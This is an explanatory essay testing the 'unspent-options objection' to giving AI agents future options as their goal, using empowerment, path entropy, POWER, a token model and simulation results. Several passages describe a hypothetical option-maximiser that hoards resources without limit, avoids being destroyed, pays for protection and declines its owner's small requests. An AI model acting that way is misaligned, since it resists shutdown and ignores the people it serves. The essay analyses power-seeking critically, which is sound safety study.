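# Would an agent that maximises its options ever use them? The unspent-options objection

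## What it means to make future options an AI system's goal

Designers usually give an artificial agent a task, such as winning a game or keeping a pole upright. Some researchers have instead proposed giving it the goal of keeping as many future courses of action open as possible, whatever those might be good for. The unspent-options objection is that options are worth having only if somebody eventually uses them, and that an agent with this goal would keep gathering power without ever using it.

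An agent is anything that selects actions in response to what it senses, such as a bacterium, a person or a program. Its goal is the quantity that its choices tend to increase; calling this a goal doesn't imply that the agent has feelings. An *option* is a course of action or an outcome that the agent could bring about from its current situation. To *exercise* an option (or use it, or spend it) is to take it, which often removes others. For example, someone with a single open train ticket can go to York or Bristol, but going to York uses up the ticket, so she can no longer use it to go to Bristol.

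An agent pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* for what it leads to. Options are normally instrumental. In *Empowerment*, a survey of early research on one option measure, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in front of them, and the survey explains that they like to be prepared. But people prepare for something they might need to do, so the corkscrew's value to them depends on the possibility that someone will use it. An agent that had the option as a terminal goal would value the corkscrew just as highly if nobody was ever going to use it.

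From the outside, an agent that values options as a means can be hard to tell apart from one that values them as an end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to formalise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, is that agents with very different terminal goals would pursue many of the same instrumental ones. For example, a stamp collector and a general both do better with more money. Seeing an agent accumulate options therefore reveals little about its terminal goal, just as a growing bank account could belong to a saver or a miser. The miser corresponds to the *pure option-maximiser*, an agent whose only terminal goal is to have as many future options as possible.

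To build such an agent, a designer needs a number for it to increase. An *option measure* expresses how many options a situation offers, usually as a logarithm in bits, so doubling the options adds one bit. Three measures matter most to the argument, and their inventors designed them for quite different uses.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated an agent's actions as messages that it sends through the world to its own sensors. Suppose the agent performs a sequence of *n* actions and then reads its sensors. How much could that reading reveal about which sequence it chose? If every sequence leads to the same reading, nothing. If each leads to a different one, everything. Information theorists call the most that can get through a channel its capacity, and *empowerment* is the capacity of this one:

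$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n ; S_{t+n})$$

Here *s* is the state the agent starts from, *Aⁿ* is the action sequence and *Sₜ₊ₙ* is the sensor reading after the last action. *I* is the mutual information, the average number of bits the reading gives about the sequence. The maximum is over all ways of choosing sequences at random.

Salge and colleagues show that in a world without chance, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Eight reachable states give log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one gives zero. On an endless grid where the agent can step in four directions or stand still, Klyubin and colleagues count 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells within *n* steps, which is 5 cells (2.3 bits) for one step and 61 cells (5.9 bits) for five.

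Unreliable control gives an agent less empowerment. If a switch turns a lamp on or off as chosen nine times out of ten and does the opposite otherwise, its user has about 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with one bit if the switch always worked. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, therefore describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states that the agent can bring about.

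An agent's empowerment includes only the control it can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could both push and see. The agent's five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79 near the box because it could now bring about roughly 220 combinations of its own position and the box's, even though nobody in the example needed the box to be anywhere in particular. When the agent's sensor no longer showed the box, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere again.

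Empowerment is vulnerable to the objection because it concerns only what the agent *could* do. Its inventors distinguish an agent's potential to change the world from the change it actually makes, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of actual reward. To turn the measure into behaviour, a programmer has the agent estimate the empowerment of each state that its next action might lead to, then take the action with the highest score. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies this procedure to several agents at once. The eight places behind a score of 3 bits are counted as places the agent might go, and arriving at one of them earns it nothing beyond the empowerment available there.

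### Causal path entropy

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, came to the subject from physics. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's overall condition. In place of arrangements at one moment they took whole histories, meaning every path that a system might follow from its present state over the next stretch of time τ. The *causal path entropy* of a present state *X* is

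$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))\;\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each path *x(t)* that starts from the present *x(0)* by the logarithm of that probability, adds up the results over all paths, and reverses the sign. The constant *k* sets the physical units. Without it, and with logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

People often describe this as counting possible futures, which is close but not quite right. Four equally likely paths give 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, there are still four futures but only 0.24 bits. A second formula turns the measure into motion:

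$$F = T_c\,\nabla S_c$$

The force *F* pushes the system towards states with more path entropy, and *T* sets how strong the force is. For instance, a particle in a box moves towards the centre, the point farthest from the walls.

Path entropy is easy to confuse with empowerment, and the two are equal when every option is a single path and all paths are equally likely. But they treat chance differently. A leaf in a gusty yard with eight equally likely paths ahead of it has 3 bits of path entropy but zero empowerment, because it controls none of them. Conversely, in a fully deterministic system, where empowerment is easiest to compute, Wissner-Gross and Freer's force is zero because only one path leads from each state.

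### POWER

Turner and colleagues started from a philosophical definition, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They write their formal version in capitals. Draw a goal at random, in the form of a reward for each state of the world, and work out the best that an agent in state *s* could do by that goal. POWER is the average of this figure over all the goals one might have drawn:

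$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

*R* is the reward function, drawn from a distribution *D*. *V\** is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state *s*, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

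Suppose every state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1. In a dead end the agent takes whatever that state happens to pay, which averages 1/2. If it can choose between two places and stay there, it picks the better one, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. The same arithmetic extends to larger choices:

| Places where the agent can go and stay | Empowerment | Path entropy (equally likely paths) | POWER (rewards between 0 and 1) |
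| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0.94 |

POWER levels off below 1 here, while the two logarithmic measures go on rising for as long as there are new places to reach.

All three are open to dispute. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of *n* and, in its usual form, considers only where the agent ends up. Two worlds with the same end points get the same score even if one also gives the agent a free choice of what happens on the way. They acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of goals, so a distribution that rewards only the dead end gives the dead end the top score. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presses this point, arguing that POWER fails to separate control from luck, since a state scores highly if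 it gives the agent a lot of reward whatever the agent does. It faults empowerment for the opposite reason, that a figure in bits has no link to any reward and so doesn't indicate what anyone could attain by their own standards.

One of Turner and colleagues' examples is the best illustration I-know-what-I-want agents and pure option-maximisers could ask for.

The agent is at a fork where the road north leads to three possible final destinations and has a POWER of 3/4, while the road north-east leads to only two of those three and has a POWER of 2/3. North is the best move for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour unless the best destination is the one the north-east road doesn't reach. An agent trying to reach a particular destination therefore usually takes the road with fewer options, whereas an agent whose terminal goal was POWER itself would always go north.

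### Who proposed options as a goal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as something for an agent to maximise. They observed that animals strive for dominance and people for money, and that good Othello players try to keep many moves available. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, they ask whether sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and a bank balance for a person might all be versions of one universal utility function. Their proposal is conditional, since their advice to seek power, money and control is for someone who "doesn't know what to do", and their slogan begins with "everything else being equal".

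Salge and colleagues keep that condition. They hypothesise that evolution produced organisms which, in the absence of specific goals, behave as if they were maximising empowerment. Options serve as a proxy for preparedness, which is itself a proxy for the prospect of surviving and reproducing. They also hypothesise that empowerment could give artificial agents a motive that helps with many later tasks, but note that an agent with this motive will not seek out the outcome people want if that outcome is not a highly empowered state. They do not consider the evidence for either hypothesis conclusive.

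Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who waits for a penalty in the middle of the goal because he can reach either side from there. The example is a good case for empowerment as a stand-in goal, but the keeper's position is valuable because he is going to dive. A program that maximises only empowerment is a pure option-maximiser, whatever its inventors intended, because its formula includes no equivalent of the shot and no "everything else being equal" condition.

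Wissner-Gross claimed more in public than in his paper with Freer, which ends cautiously with a "potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior". In his 2013 TEDx talk, *A new equation for intelligence*, he presented the force formula as the equation of the title. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence" and stressed that his software needed no explicit goal. That last claim is a little misleading, because the software had no task but still had the goal of raising path entropy.

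He also thought the idea could be used to build AI. In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggested that intelligence may emerge from trying to take control of all possible futures, and that an AI system able to rewrite itself might tend to get better and better at maximising its future possibilities. Asked how friendly such a system would be, he said there was no universal answer yet. Of the three groups, he came closest to presenting future freedom of action as the only goal an intelligent system needs.

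Turner and his co-authors built POWER to analyse agents that already have some other goal, not to serve as a goal itself. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats the tendency to seek power as a danger to reduce. The agents in their theorems keep options open because they are going to use one, so the theorems are not evidence about an agent that wants only options. More recent proposals, including *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), would have AI systems protect the options of people, who have purposes of their own.

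When an agent collects options for itself, a high score on any of these measures shows only that it could do a great deal. Someone deciding whether to build it also needs to know whether it would ever use those options.

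## How to test whether the agent would ever use its options

The unspent-options objection contains a prediction about what an option-maximiser would do and a verdict on what its options would be worth. It has three premises:

1. An option has value only through its use for some end.
2. The agent's score counts the options it holds, not the ends it reaches.
3. Using an option usually removes others.

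Premises 2 and 3 are enough to predict that the agent will hoard, meaning that it will gather and guard options without using them for any further end. If the score rises only with the number of options held, and using an option lowers that number, then using it lowers the score. An agent that is good at raising its score will therefore leave the option unused. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether options are worth anything. An agent that scored itself by how many buttons it owned would hoard buttons for the same reason.

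The verdict that the hoard is worthless does depend on premise 1. Someone who thinks freedom of choice is good in itself can accept the prediction and still approve of the agent. A designer who agrees that unused options are worthless can still reject the objection by denying that her agent would leave them unused. The prediction and the verdict therefore need different evidence, because a simulation can show whether an agent hoards options but not whether the hoard is worth having.

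Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013), in the New Yorker article *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, disputed Wissner-Gross's claim that causal entropic forces explain intelligent behaviour. They argued that the theory wrongly predicts that agents will hold on to their options. Apes prefer grapes to cucumbers, they wrote, and an ape that can have either grabs the grapes instead of waiting for ever to keep its options open. People who marry deliberately restrict their options, which doesn't make marriage irrational. Because their argument was about behaviour, Marcus and Davis didn't need to say what options are worth. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, thought they were mainly attacking the publicity for the theory, and found the original paper quite sober.

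At least one defender of empowerment accepts the prediction too. Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that AI systems should maximise people's empowerment. When Charlie Steiner and Steven Byrnes raised the objection in comments on his essay, he agreed that an agent optimising purely for empowerment would always choose long-term empowerment over any short-term gain.

### What the score counts

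Anyone can check premise 2 by reading the formula that the agent maximises, although the formula for empowerment is easy to misread. It contains a maximum over all the ways of choosing an action sequence, but Salge and colleagues explain that the distribution of actions that achieves this maximum is different from the one that describes the agent's behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about a person whose empowerment depends on what a robot does. It describes the maximiser as "a device for scoring the state", which isn't meant to predict what the person will do.

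Some objectives with "empowerment" in their name do reward an agent for using its options. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, separate two quantities, a distinction they trace to a 2011 doctoral thesis by Philippe Capdepuy. *Potential empowerment* is the original measure, the most control an agent could have from where it stands. *Effective empowerment* is the control that it actually exerts:

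$$E_{\text{eff}} = I(Z\,;\,S')$$

Here *Z* is an instruction that the program draws at random and the agent turns into movements, and *S′* is where the agent is at some later time. The formula gives the number of bits that the later state reveals about the instruction.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between effective and potential empowerment with a hiker. Eight trails lead from a mountain top to eight different valleys, and the hiker draws a number from 1 to 8 and walks down the matching trail. Anyone who finds her in a valley can tell which number she drew, so her effective empowerment is 3 bits. If she stays at the top whatever number she draws, her effective empowerment is zero, but her potential empowerment is still 3 bits because she could have gone down any of the trails. A hiker who wanted only potential empowerment would climb to the top and stay there.

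An agent that maximises effective empowerment doesn't hoard its options, since it scores nothing unless it keeps using them. But it has no reason to prefer any particular outcome. It chooses among its options at random, and its score would be just as high if it had chosen another. It therefore matters whether an agent would use its options for a purpose, as well as whether it would use them at all.

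The two quantities are easy to confuse because researchers use one word for both. According to Ji and colleagues, most large-scale work has maximised effective empowerment or something close to it, and some of that work uses only the word "empowerment". They know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous environments. Activity in a trained "empowerment" system may therefore be no evidence of how a pure option-maximiser would behave, because a pure option-maximiser would maximise potential empowerment.

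### The token model

A small numerical model shows how the prediction works for an agent that scores itself by the options it holds. The agent starts with 100 tokens. In each period it can spend as many as it likes, and the ones it keeps grow by 5% before the next period. The tokens could stand for money, fuel or anything else that an agent can either hold or use up. The option measure is

$$M = \log_2(1 + \text{tokens})$$

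An agent with 100 tokens can spend any whole number of them from 0 to 100, which gives it 101 possible outcomes. The model has no randomness, so *M* is the agent's empowerment over a single period. The model allows fractions of a token to keep the growth simple. The agent calculates its score at the start of each period, before it spends anything.

Here are the scores for four ways of behaving:

| Period | Keep everything | Spend only the growth | Spend half at the start, then keep the rest | Spend everything at the start |
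| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.66 | 6.66 | 6.66 | 6.66 |
| 1 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 5.74 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 6.73 | 5.81 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.36 | 6.73 | 6.37 | 0 |
| 100 | 13.68 | 6.73 | 12.68 | 0 |

Spending everything gives a score of zero from then on, since an agent with no tokens has only one possible outcome. Spending half lowers the score by almost exactly one bit in every later period, because half the tokens means about half the outcomes. Even an agent that spends only the growth, as a prudent person might, falls further and further behind one that spends nothing.

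Other spending plans do no better. For any plan in which the agent spends some tokens, a version in which it keeps them has the same score up to that point and a higher score in every later period, because the agent has more tokens. The score doesn't include whatever the tokens would have bought, so nothing offsets the loss from spending them.

The agent also never reaches a point where it has enough. After 1,000 periods of saving, it has about 1.5 × 10²³ tokens and a score of 77 bits. Spending a tenth of the tokens would still lower its next score by about 0.15 bits, so it keeps them.

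Growth makes the hoard larger, but the agent would keep its 100 tokens indefinitely even if they didn't grow. If they shrank by 5% a period, it would still keep them, since 95 tokens next period score higher than none. Any measure that rises with the number of tokens leads to the same behaviour, so a designer can't solve the problem by replacing the logarithm with, say, a square root.

The test has to examine the agent's objective as well as its record, because agents with different objectives can behave identically for a long time. Suppose a second agent in the model wants to buy as much as it can in period 20. Like the first agent, it spends nothing at first, because its tokens are growing. The two behave identically until period 20, when the second agent spends all 265 of its tokens. Spending them raises its score, but spending wouldn't raise the first agent's. Cannell similarly expects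 the plans of advanced AI systems to look very similar at first and diverge later, whether the systems are selfish or altruistic.

### When the agent would spend

The word "usually" in premise 3 matters because using an option doesn't always leave an agent with fewer. The pure option-maximiser compares the options it would have later if it used one now with those it would have if it didn't. In several kinds of case, using the option leaves it with as many or more.

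The most important reason for the agent to spend tokens is investment. Suppose it has 100 tokens and can spend 20 on a machine that raises the growth rate of the rest from 5% to 10%. If it buys the machine, it is behind for four periods. In period 5 it has 129 tokens, compared with 128 without the machine, and by period 100 its score is 20.07 bits instead of 13.68. An agent that looks far enough ahead therefore buys the machine. A program that scored only its next state would refuse, because it would have 88 tokens instead of 105. But the agent will only keep the extra tokens or spend them on another such machine.

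Ji and colleagues simulate an agent that starts at the bottom of a hallway in a grid world, with a key at the top. Parts of the grid are closed to an agent without the key. An agent that maximises potential empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the centre of the room, the place from which it could reach the most. Fetching the key is purposeful behaviour, but its only purpose is to make the closed areas accessible. An observer might wrongly guess that the agent wanted something in one of them.

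People can also explain away any behaviour as investment. Wissner-Gross says an ape eats because a well-fed ape can do more things afterwards. Cannell similarly treats most human spending as conversion from one kind of empowerment to another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and an expensive submarine trip provides a story to tell. He allows some exceptions, such as an expensive meal that someone eats at home alone. Marcus and Davis reasonably object that the theory survives only if its defenders change what counts as an option in every new situation. If an observer can decide after the event that a marriage increased the couple's options because two people can do things that one can't, no marriage could count against the theory. The prediction is testable only if testers choose the option measure before they look at what the agent did.

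Some uses leave the agent with all its options because it can undo them. A person who turns on a lamp can turn it off again, and someone who borrows a library book can return it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that an empowerment-driven agent might in practice stay in a fairly small area, among many states it could switch between. If the agent loses nothing by switching, it may switch all day without raising or lowering its score. In practice, very little use can be completely undone, since moving takes time and energy and wears out parts, and each of these small losses gives the agent a reason to stay still.

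Options that are about to expire are a similar case. If all the tokens vanish at the end of the period whatever the agent does, keeping them has no advantage. If only half the tokens expire each period, the agent still does better to keep them, because it will have the other half next period. If it can exchange expiring tokens for something durable, it will, which is investment again. The agent would swap a voucher that expires at midnight for a token that lasts, but if the voucher could buy only a concert ticket for that evening, the agent would be indifferent between going to the concert and letting the voucher lapse.

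When two actions tie like this, the objective doesn't determine which one the agent takes. The choice depends on some detail of the program, such as a random number or the order of the actions in a list. For example, if eating the grapes and eating the cucumber leave Marcus and Davis's ape with equally many options, an option measure gives it no reason to prefer the grapes.

A programmer might tell the agent to do what its owner wants whenever two actions score the same. In the token model this rule would hardly ever help. Spending even one token lowers the agent's score in the next period by about 0.014 bits, so the agent would not spend one on a cup of tea its owner asked for.

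Finally, a measure can reach a ceiling. If the agent can spend at most 1,000 tokens in any one period, having more than 1,000 adds no further outcomes, so the measure stops rising at 9.97 bits. An agent that keeps everything reaches this ceiling in period 48. It can then spend about 88 tokens without lowering its next score, and about 48 in each period after that. Jung and colleagues show why empowerment stops rising when extra means bring no extra outcomes. If an agent has 100 actions and 99 of them have the same effect, its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as that of an agent with two choices.

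A ceiling removes the agent's reason to keep its surplus but gives it no reason to spend it. Even with a ceiling, an agent that might lose half its tokens has a reason to go on saving, because 2,000 are safer than 1,000. A measure that levels off but never stops rising has no ceiling. Under the assumptions used earlier, POWER is 0.941 for an agent that can choose among 16 places and 0.944 for one that can choose among 17. The gain is small, but an agent that wanted only POWER would still give up anything that doesn't affect its score to get it.

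### Why "never acts" is too strong

A pure option-maximiser would stay active. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes a maxim from Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." An agent that followed this maxim would have a reason to acquire options as long as there were more to acquire, and it would have to protect the ones it had.

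Protection can take up a large share of the agent's resources. Suppose that in each period there is a 10% chance that a thief takes every token, and that a guard who prevents this costs 3 tokens a period. The agent's expected score next period is 0.9 × 6.73, or 6.06 bits, without the guard and 6.68 bits with the guard. The agent therefore hires the guard and keeps paying for as long as the threat lasts, so someone who saw only its accounts would see regular spending. Judging by the next period's score alone, the agent would pay up to 37 of its 100 tokens for one period of protection.

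The agent would have an especially strong reason to keep itself running. Salge and colleagues point out that having no empowerment is equivalent, in empowerment terms, to being dead, so an agent that maximises it is naturally averse to death. In the token model, spending everything and being destroyed both bring the score to zero, so the agent avoids both.

More accurately, the prediction is that a pure option-maximiser uses an option only when doing so leaves it with at least as many options as it would otherwise have had. It might build power stations, do research or negotiate treaties, and some of this might be useful to people. But it has no reason to act for any further end. It would leave a town dark if lighting it used up fuel without bringing the agent more options, even if lighting the town were the most useful thing it could do with a power station.

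Someone could give the agent a goal later. Ji and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know what task it will get. They prove that, when the number of states is finite and no state is more likely to be rewarding than any other, higher potential empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward the agent can expect once it learns the task. This is good evidence that options are useful preparation. But the proof assumes that the agent is given a task and then picks the skill that suits it best. A pure option-maximiser never takes that second step, because doing the task well doesn't change its score.

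Ji and colleagues' other results show that the options an agent has gathered may be of little use to someone who takes them over. In a continuous world, an agent can be able to reach any number of distinguishable outcomes whose rewards differ by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, a thermostat that could hold a room at any of a million temperatures between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees would offer nearly 20 bits of control, but nobody in the room would notice the difference. The guarantee can also fail when some states matter much more than others, because the agent may have gained control over the wrong things.

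### Applying the test to a proposed objective

The following questions apply to any proposal that gives a system future options as its goal.

1. What counts as an option, and over what period? The answer has to come before anyone looks at the system's behaviour, and it has to stay the same afterwards.
2. Does the score depend on what the agent could do, on how much control it exerts, or on what it achieves? The formula settles this, whatever name the objective has.
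3. What is one thing that people would want the system to do that would use up some of its options? Work out the later scores if it does this and if it doesn't. Suppose that the goalkeeper waiting for a penalty wants only to be able to reach as many places as possible. When the striker shoots to the left, a dive leaves him on the ground beside one post. If letting in a goal has no effect on where he can move afterwards, he scores higher by staying on his feet in the middle.
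4. If using the options gives the higher score, where does the gain come from? If it comes only from having more options later, this is an investment, and the same question applies to whatever the agent gains from it.
5. If the scores are equal, what breaks the tie, and how often would an exact tie occur once time, energy and risk are included?
6. Does anything else in the design give the agent a reason to spend, such as a second goal, an end date or a person who can set it a task? If so, the objective is no longer a pure option measure, and the calculation in question 3 has to include the addition.

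## What simulated option-seeking agents do

The prediction that a pure option-maximiser will hoard its options comes from its formula, but researchers have also built small agents of this kind and observed them. Most of these agents maximise empowerment. They work hard to get more options, then settle where they have the most. A rival group has designed an agent that scores by using its options, which shows that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on whether its score counts possible choices or choices made.

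### Why the agents settle

Empowerment agents usually step to whichever neighbouring state has the highest score. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, express this rule in a formula that amounts to

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathfrak{E}_n(s')\right]$$

Here *s′* is the state that action *a* leads to, and the average accounts for chance in the outcome. The score may depend on states many steps ahead, but the rule compares only states one step away.

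An agent that follows this rule climbs until it reaches a local maximum, a state that scores higher than all its neighbours but not necessarily higher than every other state. Suppose it can reach 20 places from where it stands, 18 from every neighbouring spot, and 40 from a spot three steps away. It stays where it is, because the first step towards the better spot would lower its score.

An empowerment agent might therefore stop moving for two reasons. It may be shortsighted, which better planning would fix, since a planner would briefly accept 18 to get 40. Or it may have reached the best state there is, in which case its objective gives it no reason to leave, however well it plans. Only the second reason supports the unspent-options objection, and a simulation in which an agent stops doesn't always show which one is responsible.

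An agent can settle in one position and still have to keep acting. Tiomkin and colleagues had an empowerment agent balance an inverted pendulum without any reward for doing so. The upright position has high empowerment because the pole responds strongly to small pushes there, but the agent has to keep correcting the pole to stop it from falling.

### Agents that build

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani apply the rule in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. Their standard agent can walk, climb one block at a time, and pick up, put down or destroy a block. It can carry only one block. To estimate the empowerment that an action leads to, the agent simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counts the different places where it ends up.

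In one experiment, a stream of lava divides a world of 5 × 6 × 5 blocks. The agent starts on the smaller side and dies if it stands next to lava. Nobody gave it the goal of crossing, but within 50 turns it usually picked up a block from a safe distance, laid it over the stream and walked across. It did this without planning the bridge as a whole, since holding a block raised its score and placing the block over the lava raised it again.

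In another experiment, lava spread across the world every five turns. No agent died in about 50 runs. Most often, agents put down a block and stood on it as the lava flowed past. Some dug a hole, covered it and dug tunnels, and others stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. Agents on islands sometimes had only one block to stand on, and then they did nothing more.

These results are good evidence that an option-maximiser stays active. The agents built bridges, tunnels and dams because building gave them more options or protected the ones they had. But once they had gained all the options they could, they had little left to do. In a third experiment, the standard agent built a staircase, and its score rose until about turn 700 of 1,000, after which the agent mostly stayed at the top.

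The closest case to the objection is a variant of the agent that can't climb. Salge, Glackin and Polani put it on top of five layers of earth, in a world three blocks wide and three deep. It could dig down at any time, so its score included most of the 45 positions below the surface. But it could never get back up, so digging would leave it with fewer places to go. It usually stayed where it was for all 1,000 turns. The nine surface positions alone would give a score of 3.2 bits, and adding all 45 unused positions below would raise it to 5.8 bits.

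*Changing the Environment* mentions an alternative measure, sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent could return. Holes the agent won't dig would then no longer count towards its empowerment, but the change wouldn't give it a reason to dig them.

### Counting the choices an agent makes

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a different goal, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. An agent with this goal scores by the variety of what it does. It maximises

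$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

The policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The first entropy, *H(A|s)*, measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the result of that action is. The weights α and β set how much each kind of variety counts, and γ is the discount factor. In most of the experiments α is 1 and β is 0, so only the variety of actions counts.

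Consider an agent on an open grid that can step in any of eight directions or stand still. Its empowerment over one step depends only on where those nine actions could take it, while its occupancy reward depends on which of them it takes:

| What the agent does | One-step empowerment | Occupancy reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always stands still | 3.17 bits | 0 bits |
| Stands still nine times in ten, otherwise steps in a random direction | 3.17 bits | 0.77 bits |
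| Takes each of the nine actions equally often | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

An occupancy agent still has a reason to want options, because it can't vary its actions if only one is available. It also has a reason to survive. Suppose it is five steps from food and has just enough energy to get there. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering at random until it starves earns at most 15.5 bits. Walking straight to the food earns nothing on the way, but if the agent could then choose freely among nine actions for ever, it would earn about 301 bits. It therefore behaves predictably when it has to in order to survive.

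In the token model, an occupancy agent has a single token that doesn't grow, and in each period it can keep the token or spend it. After spending it, the agent has only one possible action for ever and earns nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's best policy is to spend the token with a probability of about 3.3% in each period, so it keeps the token for about 30 periods on average, whereas a pure option-maximiser would never spend it.

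### The four rooms

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested their occupancy agent in four connected rooms, each a grid of 5 × 5 cells with food in one corner. The agent loses a unit of energy at every step, can store up to 100 units, and dies if it runs out. They compared it with a random walker and with an agent that earned a reward for staying alive and a tiny extra one for reaching food. To make the comparison fair, they had the reward-seeking agent take a random action 45% of the time, the highest rate at which it still survived as long as the occupancy agent.

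The occupancy agent stored energy, then travelled through all four rooms, visiting every cell unless the food provided very little energy. When its energy was low, it stopped varying its actions and went directly to food. The reward-seeking agent spent most of its time near one food source. The random walker died before it had explored much.

In a second experiment, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. It could lure the cat away by running round an obstacle in either direction. A reward-seeking mouse went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits, while the occupancy mouse went each way about equally often. Using both directions added variety without making the food easier to reach.

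The same researchers put an empowerment agent in the four rooms. It started in the middle of one room, scored states by where it could get in five steps, and broke ties at random. Although five steps were enough to take it into the next room, it preferred the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells, and left for the food when its energy ran low. It alternated between these two places, with little variety in its route. In a test with a pole on a moving cart, the empowerment agent kept the pole close to upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side.

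Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that empowerment agents tend to collapse into deterministic behaviour, in which the state of the world almost completely determines their next action. This is partly due to the rule for choosing actions rather than the goal. An agent that must always take the highest-scoring action can vary its behaviour only when scores tie or its estimates are noisy. An occupancy agent, by contrast, scores by being unpredictable. The empowerment agent's return to the middle of the room after each meal is more informative, because it ate to keep its options and then stood where it had the most.

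### Two food sources

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (September 2026), Mylonas and Moreno-Bote repeated the comparison in a world where agents can't see everything. The world is a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, each source has a one-in-five chance of switching between full and empty. An agent has to visit a source to find out whether it has food. The agent can store up to 30 units of energy, and a meal provides 15.

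The empowerment agent went to one of the two food sources and explored only the area around it. The occupancy agent moved between them, making 13.3 trips per thousand steps and spending only 26% of its time standing on a source. It roamed widely when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the empowerment agent's score covered only five steps and the two sources are eight steps apart. When the agent was at one source, the other had no effect on its score. The occupancy agent's discount factor gave it an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge the five-step limit and say a longer horizon would have taken too much computing time. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps but almost 9.8 million sequences of ten. A ten-step agent could have taken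 both sources into account, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have travelled between them.

The trip count also comes from a different comparison, with agents that use active inference, a method in which an agent tries to reach preset preferred states and reduce its uncertainty. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote ran these agents at various levels of randomness. The least random one stayed beside a single source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps, while the most random one roamed and survived for 539. The occupancy agent lived about as long as one of the more random, short-lived versions. In this world, using more of the grid appears to have shortened survival, which is consistent with the premise that using an option usually removes others.

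### Staying put and hoarding power

None of these agents hoarded power, because their worlds contained almost nothing to hoard. The block-world agent could carry only one block, and the others had energy stores with limited capacity. They had no money to save and nobody to compete with or control. An agent that stands in the middle of a room keeps its options open without leaving anyone worse off. The simulations support only one part of the objection's prediction, that an agent will leave an available option unused if using it would lower its score. The claim that it would gather resources without limit still depends on the formula and the token model.

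The worlds are also tiny, with 104 cells in the four rooms and 25 in the later grid. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did train an occupancy agent to control a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to walk, jump and spin without instructions, but they ran their empowerment comparisons only in the four rooms and on the cart. Both comparisons come from researchers with a stake in the rival principle, since Rubén Moreno-Bote is an author of both papers. Their results are plausible and match what Salge, Glackin and Polani found with their own agents. A fairer test would give both kinds of agent the same horizon and something they could accumulate.

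### Would rewarding use answer the objection?

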